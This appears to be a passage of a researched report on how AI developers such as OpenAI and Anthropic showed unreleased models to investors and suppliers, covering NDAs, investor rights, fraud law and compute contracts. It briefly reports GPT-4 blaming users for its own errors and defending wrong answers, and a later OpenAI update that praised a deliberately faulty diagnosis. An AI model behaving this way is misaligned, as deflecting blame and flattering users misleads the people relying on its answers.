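According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's staff began exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022, at about the time of the dinner. They and OpenAI carried out red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They used the model without added safeguards to find out the limits of its abilities and what harmful answers it would give. OpenAI also benefited, because both companies' findings helped improve the model.

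The project was so secret that Lee described joining it as being "pulled into the tent". He chose a few researchers to work with him. He tested the model on two parts of the US medical licensing exam and wrote a report of a couple of hundred pages, which he could show to very few people. He sent copies to Gates and to Sébastien Bubeck, the first researcher he had brought in.

Over several months, Lee's group found patterns that dinner guests would probably have missed. The model handled basic calculus well but made strange, elementary mistakes in statistics. When a user pointed out an error, its reply sometimes attributed the error to the user. Its answers also included fabricated information, though less often as OpenAI improved it.

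Bubeck and his colleagues published their experiments in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a title that reflects their view that GPT-4 showed early signs of a general ability to reason. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said that after trying their first mathematical puzzles, they wondered whether the model had found the answers on the internet. He then asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making figures in mathematical papers. The drawing was crude but had a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, and further experiments convinced him that the model had composed the drawing rather than copied it.

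The same researchers found serious weaknesses. Bubeck said GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level problems yet fail to add two numbers. The researchers gave the model a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked which single digit to change to get a particular new total. A person would try a few changes before answering, but GPT-4 picked a digit almost at random, got the answer wrong and then kept making mistakes while justifying its first choice.

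These experiments are much better evidence than the dinner, because the researchers chose their own tasks, had months to repeat them and published failures as well as successes. But the researchers worked for OpenAI's largest investor and did not know exactly what data OpenAI had trained the model on.

Microsoft also put GPT-4 into a product before publicly naming the model. Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* reports, citing Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search engine, that OpenAI demonstrated the model to Microsoft in the summer of 2022 and that Microsoft was impressed enough to build it into Bing. Prometheus was Microsoft's name for its method of combining the model with search results. Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Neowin noted that until 14 March, the company would say only that the service used Prometheus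 and a "next-generation" OpenAI model.

### The investment of January 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Gates sets the biology challenge |
| Late summer 2022 | Microsoft's staff begin testing GPT-4 |
| Early September 2022 | OpenAI demonstrates the model at Gates's house |
| Late November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which uses the weaker GPT-3.5 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI |
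| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens the Bing preview, which runs on GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 under its own name |

Microsoft and OpenAI described their January deal only as a multiyear, multibillion-dollar investment, but press reports put it at $10bn. GeekWire puts Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI by the end of 2023 at more than $10bn.

Microsoft therefore committed the money after several of its leaders had seen GPT-4 and its researchers had been testing it for months. Other investors could judge OpenAI only by ChatGPT and earlier models, unless OpenAI had shown them GPT-4 too. The guests at Gates's dinner could also act on what they saw, since Nadella ran Microsoft and Guthrie was responsible for the data centres that OpenAI depended on. Guthrie called the evening his "aha" moment about AI.

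The dates can't show that the dinner caused the investment. ChatGPT became popular in the weeks before the announcement, which gave Microsoft an obvious commercial reason to invest more. However, a deal of this size takes time to negotiate, and talks may have begun before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft was already OpenAI's cloud provider and main backer, and Nadella had favoured OpenAI's language models since 2019.

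In 2021 Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard published a mathematical paper on why AI models need far more parameters than researchers had assumed. The paper also helped to convince Nadella and other Microsoft executives to spend billions more on AI infrastructure, according to GeekWire, and Lee called it a major moment in the company's work on AI.

Gates, Guthrie and Lee described what they had seen, but none said it had led to the investment. Ribas's account of Bing is the clearest evidence that a private demonstration changed what Microsoft did, but it concerns a product rather than the investment. The demonstrations probably helped with the investment mainly by removing doubts. Microsoft's executives had doubted the value of OpenAI's research five years earlier, but the company was now about to launch a search engine that ran on OpenAI's newest model.

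### How to judge a demonstration

Gates's challenge was a better test than most demonstrations because he named the exam and the passing score in advance. This kept OpenAI from choosing a subject that suited its model and made it hard for Gates to raise the standard afterwards. But it also gave OpenAI more than two months to prepare for a popular school exam with plenty of material online.

Sal Khan's account on Gates's podcast raises a doubt about whether OpenAI followed Gates's rule against special training. Khan, who runs the online school Khan Academy, said OpenAI's staff told him they wanted to make the model really good at AP biology and asked to use Khan Academy's large collection of questions to "either evaluate or train" it. Gates's rule allowed OpenAI to evaluate the model on those questions but not to train it on them. Khan did not say which they did, and the guests at the dinner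 had no way to check.

Even if the model had memorised a fair number of the answers, its score would still be evidence that it could answer new questions. If the 60 questions were a random sample and all new to the model, a score of 59 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to almost 100% for its true success rate. If it had memorised 30 of the answers, it still got at least 29 of the other 30 questions right, and the lower limit for new questions would be about 83%. If it had memorised 50, the evidence would be much weaker, because nine correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 56%.

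Fresh questions make it harder for a model to rely on memorised answers. When OpenAI showed Khan the model, he asked it to explain why the other answers to a biology question were wrong and then to write ten more questions like it. A memorised list of answers would not have helped with either request.

Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove that language models of this type could never reason, and he brought an example of a problem they supposedly couldn't solve to a meeting with Gates and Lee. Gates, who had recently hosted OpenAI's team, suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it on the spot. This was an even better test because OpenAI could hardly have prepared for the question and Bubeck had more reason than anyone else in the room to hope the model would fail.

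BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks, included an identifying code so that researchers could tell if a model had seen the files. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, so Bubeck concluded that its training data had included BIG-bench and that its score on those tasks would mean little.

Passing an exam also doesn't show that a model can do a job, even if the questions are new. GPT-4 passed practice interviews for software engineers and outscored every human user on one set of questions for jobs at Amazon. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it, because such tests don't measure abilities that nearly all people have, such as remembering today's work tomorrow. A financier who is told that a model passed a professional exam should therefore ask to see it do the job.

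One session is also a weak test of reliability. A model that goes badly wrong once in every 1,000 conversations would get through 70 questions without such a failure about 93% of the time, so guests at a dinner party would probably never see one. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even months of testing can miss problems that appear in wider use. Microsoft learned only during Bing's public preview that very long chats could make the system repetitive or change its tone, and it responded by limiting the length of each chat.

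Recording failures matters because an impressed audience tends to explain them away. Gates recalled in 2025 that the model got one question at the dinner totally wrong, but it had done so well on the others that the guests kept thinking they must be mistaken. That question was probably the one it missed out of the 60, although Gates didn't say so. The guests later learned that early versions were very weak at mathematics. A written record of every answer would have pointed to this weakness, which the score of 59 didn't show.

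Guthrie said the answer to the question about the sick child impressed the room more than anything else. Gates had made up the question on the spot, so OpenAI could not have rehearsed the answer. But the question was a weak test because it has no correct answer, so the guests could judge the reply only by how it made them feel.

An independent operator should choose the questions, enter them and keep the results. At the dinner, OpenAI's team entered the exam questions. The outside expert helped guard against generous marking, but someone who only marks the answers can't tell whether the questions were new or whether OpenAI had tried them before. The operator should also record which version of the model is running, because an investor who sees an early version can't assume that the released one will behave the same way. Lee tests new models by showing them a diagnosis with two deliberate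 mistakes to see whether they will tell him he is wrong. After an update in 2025, one of OpenAI's later models praised the faulty diagnosis for its creativity, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

By these standards, the dinner was good evidence that GPT-4 could do difficult work in biology, but weak evidence of how dependable it would be. Paying customers could already try such tasks themselves when Semafor's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (2023) covered Brockman's public demonstration on release day.

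### Who knew about GPT-4, and what reached the press

Knowledge of the model spread well beyond Microsoft's leadership. Besides the thirty or so people at Gates's house, about 40 Khan Academy employees worked with GPT-4 under an NDA. Khan had asked what his organisation would get for helping with the biology questions, and OpenAI had suggested access to the model. So OpenAI was using early access to obtain useful material as well as to impress financiers. Khan and his chief learning officer used the model through Slack, a workplace messaging service, and by December or January his staff were building prototypes of a tutoring program.

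While GPT-4 was still secret, Lee was writing a book about its use in medicine with the journalist Carey Goldberg and Zak Kohane of Harvard Medical School. Winaero's *The Bing chatbot is actually based on the GPT-4 language model* lists Duolingo and Stripe among the companies working on products that used GPT-4 when it came out, so some of their employees had probably seen it before then too.

Few accurate details came out, even though so many people were involved. Fortune (2023) reported that it had been no secret for a year or more that a model named GPT-4 was in development, but that people outside OpenAI had speculated wildly about what it would be. This speculation suggests that no reliable description was circulating.

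Gates gave one of the better clues in his interview with Konrad, shortly after the January investment. He described the biology challenge and said that OpenAI's progress over the summer had surprised him. He added that people using ChatGPT were now seeing most of what he had seen, but that he had also seen newer work. He didn't name GPT-4 or give a score, but a careful reader at a competing laboratory could have concluded that OpenAI had something better than ChatGPT and that it was probably good at biology.

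From 7 February, anyone admitted to the Bing preview could use GPT-4, so competitors no longer needed a leak. Journalists disagreed about how well Microsoft had hidden which model Bing used. GeekWire wrote that people had largely assumed it was GPT-4, while Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model* treated the confirmation as a surprise. A few days before the release, Microsoft's German subsidiary announced that GPT-4 was coming the following week and would handle more than text. Gates published the exam score on 21 March, a week after the release.

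## 2023 to 2024: Nondisclosure agreements and limits on investors

The Khan Academy employees who tried GPT-4 in 2022 worked under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Secrecy is harder to arrange in a funding round, because professional investors look at many companies and often refuse to sign anything at first. A large round, however, usually begins with a pitch and an NDA. The investor then reads the company's documents, questions its engineers, signs the final terms, and afterwards receives regular reports.

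AI developers rarely publish their contracts with investors. But the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture funds, publishes template contracts that many startups adapt, and these show what investors and companies usually promise each other.

### The first pitch

Few venture funds will sign an NDA before a first meeting. A former venture capital executive recalled in Day Pitney's *Why Won't Professional Investors Sign NDAs* (2019) that only a handful of founders, all inexperienced, had asked for one in almost nine years. Funds see hundreds of business plans a year, as Wilson Sonsini's *Should you require a signed NDA from a potential VC investor* points out, and an NDA with one company could stop them from investing in similar ones. Their partners also sit on the boards of companies the funds have backed, where they may have a legal duty to share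 information that an NDA would require them to keep secret.

Morgan Lewis' *Should Venture Capital Firms Sign NDAs* gives a more cynical reason for funds not to sign NDAs. Many young companies fail, and a failed company's most valuable asset may be a claim that a fund broke its NDA. The law firm also warns funds against writing in an email that they always keep business plans confidential, because that statement could create a legal duty to do so.

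A developer should leave out of a first pitch anything it couldn't bear a competitor to learn. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the slides that Anthropic was using to raise money and described them in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. Anthropic planned a model called Claude-Next that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day and would require $1bn of spending over 18 months. It expected training to take about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Claude-Next was still a plan, so there was no model for investors to see.

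A competitor could still use the figure of 10^25 operations to estimate how much hardware Anthropic wanted and for how long, but could not tell whether the model would work. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip at the time, can perform about 312 trillion operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips need about 93 days to perform 10^25 operations. Anthropic raised $450m that May.

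### The nondisclosure agreement

Funds are more willing to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in later rounds. Morgan Lewis explained in 2015 that an older company may have detailed trade secrets and refuse to talk without an NDA, and that funds competing for a deal may sign one to gain an advantage. A developer is in an even better position to insist on an NDA when investors want more shares than it is selling.

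NVCA's *Confidentiality Agreement* is a model NDA for a venture fund that receives a company's secrets. Lawyers at life-science funds developed it because biotech investors generally sign such agreements, while technology investors generally avoid them. Its terms favour the fund, so a sought-after AI developer could probably get stricter ones.

| Subject | Term in the model NDA | What it means for an unreleased model |
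|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Valuable private information that the company marks as confidential. The company must confirm anything spoken or shown in writing within 30 days | A demonstration may have no protection if the developer forgets to follow it up |
| Permitted use | Evaluating the proposed deal | The fund can't use what it saw to advise another developer |
| Permitted recipients | Staff and representatives who need to know and owe similar duties. Optional wording adds co-investors, lenders and consultants | People at several organisations may learn about one demonstration |
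| Exclusions | Information that is public, that the fund already had or properly got elsewhere, or that its staff developed independently | If someone else leaks a fact to the press, the fund no longer has to keep it secret |
| Competitors | The fund may invest in them if it respects the limits on use and disclosure | Seeing one developer's model doesn't stop a fund from backing another |
| Duration | Covers six months of disclosures, with secrecy for one to three years from the date of the agreement | The later the demonstration, the shorter its protection |
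| Remedies | A court order to stop a breach, as well as other legal remedies | Helps only if the developer learns of the breach in time |

Under the one-year option, information that a fund receives on the last day of the six-month period is protected for only six months. A fund that saw GPT-4 at Gates's dinner on those terms could have been free to discuss it before OpenAI released it. Such short protection might not matter much for a model that is about to come out, but a developer may want to keep a training method secret for years.

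The model NDA also forbids the company from revealing, without the fund's consent, that the fund has received information or that the two are in talks. Clauses like this may partly explain why so few private demonstrations are on record.

Gibson Dunn's *National Venture Capital Association Addresses “Shadow Trading” Concerns* explains a clause about trading in other companies' shares that NVCA added in the summer of 2025. NVCA was responding to the case of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. He learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation and bought options on the shares of Incyte, a similar company, making more than $100,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, persuaded a jury that he had breached a duty to Medivation by using its confidential information to trade.

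Venture funds worried that an NDA might create a similar duty for them. Under the new clause, a fund owes the company no duty to avoid trading other companies' securities, public or private, even if it uses confidential information to do so. So a fund that has seen an impressive unreleased model could buy shares in the developer's chip supplier without breaking the NDA. Read literally, the clause would also let the fund buy a stake in a private competitor because of what it had seen. Gibson Dunn cautions that a fund may have duties from other sources, for example if one of its partners is a director of the company.

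### The document room and the technical session

After signing a nondisclosure agreement, investors usually get access to a data room, an online collection of the company's accounts, contracts and forecasts. The developer may include test scores for an unreleased model, but its ordinary business documents can reveal just as much. A sudden rise in forecast revenue may show when the developer expects to release a model, and a large chip order may show how big the next one will be.

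Investors' engineers may then question the developer's researchers and perhaps try the model. Answering questions about how the model works is riskier for the developer than demonstrating it, because a good answer could save a competitor months of failed experiments.

An optional clause in NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) bars foreign investors from receiving certain non-public technical information, because access to it can give the US government grounds to review the investment for national-security risks. The drafting notes say that it may be unclear what this information includes and suggest that companies may prefer to give some foreign investors only financial information. A developer raising money from sovereign wealth funds might be able to demonstrate a model to them but not discuss its training methods.

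### What investors can see after they invest

The investors' rights agreement takes effect when investors buy their shares. It gives information rights to "major investors", who hold more than an agreed number of shares. The template version entitles them to annual and quarterly accounts, an approved budget and, optionally, monthly accounts. The budget may be the most revealing of these for an AI developer. It covers the coming year month by month, so a jump in computing costs could show when the next big training run will start.

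Under the model agreement, major investors may also visit the company, inspect its books and question its officers, but the company can refuse to show them anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential. The agreement therefore gives investors no right to see an unreleased model. An investor that wants to see one has to negotiate for access or rely on the developer's goodwill.

People who attend board meetings may see more. In court evidence published in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to its board in the summer of 2022. The model agreement can let an investor send a non-voting observer to board meetings and receive the directors' papers, but the company may exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or prevent competitive harm. Microsoft had such an observer at OpenAI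 from November 2023 to July 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

The agreement requires investors to keep confidential information secret and to use it only for managing their investment. But they may share it with their lawyers and consultants, and with their own partners and shareholders in the ordinary course of business. They may also show it to someone who wants to buy their shares, if that person accepts the same duty of secrecy. The standard wording does not ban disclosure to competitors, but a drafting note suggests that companies consider adding such a ban.

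The agreement also doesn't stop venture funds from backing competitors. The company acknowledges that they review many businesses' plans, and agrees not to hold them liable for investing in or helping a competitor as long as they keep the company's information confidential. Under an optional clause, competitors don't receive financial reports. But a fund doesn't count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of each competing company and can't appoint directors to any of their boards. If OpenAI used this wording, a fund that owned 19% of Anthropic and couldn't appoint directors to its board could keep receiving OpenAI's financial reports.

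Some companies have less protection than the model agreement offers. Stradley Ronon's *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* warns that parties sometimes forget to include a promise of confidentiality.

### Why NDAs deter leaks poorly

An NDA deters a leak only if the potential leaker expects a penalty. Suppose that leaking a secret would be worth $5m to a fund with a stake in a competitor, and that a court would order the fund to pay $50m if the developer proved the leak. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the fund thinks the chance of proof is above 10%. If 40 people knew the secret and there is no other evidence of who leaked it, the developer would start by giving each a 2.5% chance of being the source.

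Even a developer that identifies the source of a leak may not want to sue. A lawsuit could confirm that the leaked information was accurate, and the developer would be suing a company whose money it may need again. An injunction can stop someone from passing on more documents, but it can't undo what a competitor has already learned.

An investor can leak information without deliberately breaching an agreement. A fund partner who has seen one developer solve a hard problem may be quicker to back another that wants to work on it, without mentioning the first developer to anyone. Morgan Lewis advises funds facing a long secrecy period to ask for a clause letting them use whatever their staff remember unaided. The clause protects funds from claims over knowledge their staff can't unlearn, but it also lets them use a short, memorable fact, such as that a new training method works.

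Developers therefore have good reason to be careful about whom they show a model to. OpenAI tried to go further by limiting which other companies its investors could back.

### OpenAI's request to its investors

Reid Hoffman co-founded Inflection, a competing AI developer, in 2022 while he was still on OpenAI's board. Heath published messages from that October in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he felt betrayed. Altman defended Hoffman as someone who had supported OpenAI when no one else would, but thought OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. He said only a few companies could ever do this.

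Brockman added that he was meeting Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, the next day to demonstrate "dv3". He planned to ask whether Collison would like to take part in the tender, a type of secondary sale, on condition of not investing in competing developers of large models. DV3 was another form of GPT-4's codename, Davinci 3, according to Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, so this was probably the model that Gates's guests had recently seen. (A draft chapter of a book by Nadella, also among the court exhibits, dates that dinner to 24 August 2022, which suggests that Guthrie remembered the month correctly and Gates did not.)

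This message is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI intended to show an unreleased model to a potential investor, because Brockman wrote it at the time and planned to give the demonstration himself. But it does not establish whether Collison saw the model, bought shares or accepted the condition. Stripe later built products with GPT-4, so Brockman may also have wanted Collison as a customer.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn from Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and others. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had asked these investors not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors. Three were developing large models: Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a startup Sutskever had co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Business Day's *OpenAI asks investors to avoid competitors, sources say* (2024) named the others as Perplexity, an AI search company, and Glean, which makes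 search software for businesses. Their inclusion suggests that OpenAI wanted to protect its product plans as well as its research.

Reports differed on how firm the request was. Three people familiar with the talks said OpenAI had made clear that it expected an exclusive arrangement, according to a Financial Times passage quoted by OODA Loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) described the request as not legally binding. Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (2024) reproduced another passage, in which venture investors said companies rarely insist on exclusivity. It noted that Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had already backed both OpenAI and xAI.

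Musk and xAI argued that OpenAI's alleged ban on its investors funding competitors broke antitrust law, and they asked a court to stop OpenAI from enforcing it. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 2025) reported in February 2025 that Altman had denied their account in a sworn declaration. He said he had not told any investor in the October 2024 round that they could invest in OpenAI only if they did not invest in competitors, and that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had either. He said OpenAI had instead told certain investors, who would regularly receive confidential information, that it would have to end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors.

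In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to grant the order. It gave little weight to the three newspaper articles that xAI relied on, because they were hearsay, and noted that xAI had not produced a statement from any investor. xAI's finance chief said in a late filing that one of OpenAI's investors had declined to back xAI because of the ban, but the court disregarded the filing and said it would not have changed the result. The court did not decide which account was true.

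The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. An investor who heard that backing Anthropic would end its access to OpenAI's information could easily have described that condition to a journalist as a demand for exclusivity. Altman's denial also covers only the 2024 round. Two years earlier, Brockman had planned to make a share sale subject to almost exactly the condition that Altman later denied.

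OpenAI defended the restriction as a way to share more with its investors. It argued that experienced funds are more useful when they can see sensitive information, but that a fund closely involved with a competitor could misuse it. The concern is reasonable, but a ban on funding competitors would also make it harder for those companies to raise money, even from investors who had learned no secrets. Limiting access to information is a much narrower remedy.

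Altman said he understood the restriction to be standard in the industry. NVCA's model agreement partly supports this, since it lets companies withhold reports from competitors. But according to its drafting notes, most large venture funds expect to be exempt from the definition of a competitor, and the agreement expressly allows funds to invest in competitors. OpenAI's rule may have been stricter, depending on what it meant by "non-passive", which the passage quoted by the court does not define. If the term covered only large stakes and board seats, the rule was close to the model agreement.

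Either way, many investors continued to back OpenAI's competitors. By the time of the court's decision, xAI had raised more than $11bn, some of it from OpenAI's investors, and by 2026 at least a dozen of OpenAI's venture backers had also invested in Anthropic. If OpenAI wanted exclusive investors, it largely failed to get them. The rule Altman described may have worked better, because an investor could hold shares in both OpenAI and a competitor but receive less information from OpenAI. But ending an investor's access protects only information the investor hasn't yet seen.

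### What investors heard about OpenAI's new models

On 16 November 2023, while OpenAI's employees were preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of $86bn, Altman hinted at an unreleased advance. He said at a business summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. He didn't name a model or describe what it could do. OpenAI's board dismissed him the next day, and he returned within a week.

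Altman's remark might have encouraged possible buyers of the shares, but it was only a spoken claim, and he made it in public, so it gave them no advantage over anyone else. Later that month, Reuters reported on a project called Q*, which some people at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough. Reuters could not verify its sources' claim that the model could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Neither the remark nor the report shows that the buyers saw the model themselves.

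In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning model code-named Strawberry, previously known as Q*. The Information reported in August that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry to American national-security officials. Those officials were not potential investors, so the report is not evidence that this private demonstration was meant to raise money.

OpenAI released an early version of the model, called o1-preview, on 12 September, about three weeks before it announced the $6.6bn round, so investors who were still deciding could pay for a subscription and test the model on their own problems. OpenAI may have shown it to some of them earlier, but the public release makes it hard to tell what a private showing would have added.

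### Fraud in private fundraising

A private company can refuse to tell investors about an unreleased model but can't lie to them about it. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers the purchase or sale of any security, including shares that have never traded on a stock exchange. It prohibits false statements about important facts and statements that mislead by leaving out important ones. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges for securities fraud, or for wire fraud if the deception involved emails or calls across state lines.

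Statements about existing models are easier to check than predictions. A developer's claim that its internal model passed a certain test is either true or false. Anthropic's statement that Claude-Next would be ten times more capable was a forecast. A forecast isn't fraudulent just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can be if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that contradict it.

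An NDA doesn't remove this liability. In NVCA's model NDA, the company supplies its information "as is" and accepts no responsibility for business decisions the fund makes in reliance on it. Wording like this may weaken a lawsuit by the fund, which usually has to prove that it relied on a false statement, but the SEC and prosecutors don't have to prove reliance.

Albert Saniger founded nate, a shopping app, in 2018 and told investors that its AI could complete purchases on almost any shopping website without human help, apart from occasional difficult cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil case. Both alleged that these claims were false and that nate had used them to raise more than $40m.

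According to the indictment, nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked reliably. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and the true rate of automation was effectively zero. Saniger allegedly told staff to hide the contractors' role and restricted access to the figures that would have revealed it.

Investors weren't limited to a rehearsed demonstration, because they could download the app and buy something with it. Doing so showed them that purchases went through, but not that a person had typed in the details. To find out how the purchases were made, investors would have had to see the company's internal records or watch the system run.

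Language models can write faster than people can type, so a hidden typist would be hard to pass off as one, but a developer could mislead investors in other ways. It could generate 50 answers to each question and show only the best, or use far more computing on each answer than customers would pay for. Neither is dishonest if the developer discloses it, but presenting the results as the model's normal performance could be fraud.

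In 2022, The Information reported that nate relied on human workers. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, and its investors lost almost everything. Prosecutors charged Saniger more than two years later.

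## 2025: What cloud and chip suppliers learn from compute contracts

A cloud provider reserves, powers and repairs the machines an AI developer uses, and bills for them, so it has the kind of internal records that nate's investors lacked. It can therefore learn about an unreleased model without a demonstration. This mattered more from 2025, when developers signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, often with suppliers that also bought their shares.

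### What a cloud provider can see

Large training runs are hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, and that computing power is easy to measure. The paper advises governments on how to monitor AI, but a cloud provider can measure computing power more easily than any government.

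A cloud provider can use its own reservation system to estimate how many operations a training run takes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that, so the run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the provider knows only that the true share is between 30% and 50%, its estimate ranges from 2.3 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26. Anthropic's leaked 2023 pitch included a figure for the number of operations needed to train Claude-Next.

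The model's size is harder to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The model in this example would have about 1.6 trillion parameters if the developer used 20 tokens per parameter, or about 0.5 trillion if it used 200.

A cloud provider can use power data to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. The chips in a training run work in step, so they draw a lot of power for weeks, with short dips when the run saves its progress or recovers from a fault. Chips that serve customers draw more power by day than at night. The provider can therefore tell roughly when a training run started, how often it broke down and when it ended. If the developer then reserves far more capacity for serving customers, a release is probably close.

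A provider can't tell from any of this whether the model is any good, because a failed run uses as much electricity as a successful one. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and computing power as others already had, so a provider that tracked only usage would have missed it. Nadella had the same problem judging OpenAI in January 2018, after Microsoft had hosted it for more than a year.

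A developer can also divide its work among suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool. Dividing the work this way also means that more companies see part of it.

### What encryption and contracts can hide

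Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data before using it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The hardware keeps the program and its data in protected memory that the provider's staff and software can't read, and it gives the customer signed proof of which software is running. Nvidia first added this feature to its AI chips with the H100.

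Confidential computing can hide a model's weights, training data and code from the cloud provider, but not the number of chips, the power they use, the length of the job or the volume of traffic between machines. The customer also has to trust the chip's designer, which is the cloud provider itself in the case of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss monitoring that would let an outsider check certain facts about a computing job without seeing the rest. They list leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks of monitoring computing power.

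A contract can bar a provider from using its records for anything except billing and maintenance, but that term would be as hard for the developer to enforce as an NDA.

Companies treat these figures as secrets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts of the contracts Anthropic filed with the SEC in October 2026, before its stock-market listing, were blacked out. The hidden details included chip prices, the units of capacity on which Amazon's funding depends and the revenue targets on which Google's depends. Amazon and Google still know the figures in their own contracts, and both build models that compete with Anthropic's.

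### What a chip partner has to know in advance

A new chip takes several years to design and manufacture, so a large customer has to tell the chip designer early on what it expects to run, including models that don't exist yet. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy extra TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125bn to $150bn.

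Requests for memory are especially informative about a developer's plans. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. The weights alone need seven chips with 288 gigabytes each, and storing data about users' conversations takes additional memory. A developer that asks for twice as much memory probably expects larger models, longer documents or more users per chip. If it asks for faster connections between chips, it may plan to spread each model over more chips.

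Anthropic said in November 2024 that its engineers were helping Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develop future Trainium chips and writing low-level programs to control the hardware directly. Such programs specify the calculations that a model performs most often, so they reveal more about its structure than power measurements do.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. The industry measures its largest orders by the power they consume, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI said the design would draw on what it had learned from building its models. Broadcom also helps Google develop TPUs and leases equipment to Anthropic, so it knows something about the hardware plans of three competing developers.

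### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's unreleased work

Microsoft had less need to guess from power meters or memory requests because it had negotiated rights to OpenAI's technology.

| Date | Rights to OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's position as cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A commercial licence | Exclusive provider |
| January 2025 | Licence continues | First refusal on new capacity |
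| October 2025 | Models and products until 2032. Confidential research methods until 2030, or until experts verify AGI if that comes first | No first refusal, but OpenAI buys another $250bn of Azure services |
| April 2026 | Non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032 | Primary provider, but OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud |

For years, Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's unreleased work just when it was most valuable. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but might lose access to later ones. The same could happen if OpenAI reached a set level of profit. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI.

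In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it would give up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and take a right of first refusal instead (Microsoft, 2025). The new right also gave Microsoft information, because it had to know that OpenAI wanted more capacity before it could decide whether to supply it.

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft had rights to both unreleased models and research methods. OpenAI (2025) defined the research covered by the agreement as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and gave models meant only for internal use or research as an example. The agreement is the clearest published case of a supplier with a contractual claim to models that a developer might never release.

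The agreement excluded model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models from the research category, so Microsoft's rights to those did not expire when its research rights did. OpenAI's summary does not make clear how this applies to the weights of an internal-only model. The summary also gives no deadline for handing over research methods and no standard for how fully OpenAI must explain them, so Microsoft could have a right to a method and still know too little to reproduce it.

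Other terms made this access more sensitive by allowing Microsoft to use its customer's research to become a stronger competitor. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, but OpenAI described those limits as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

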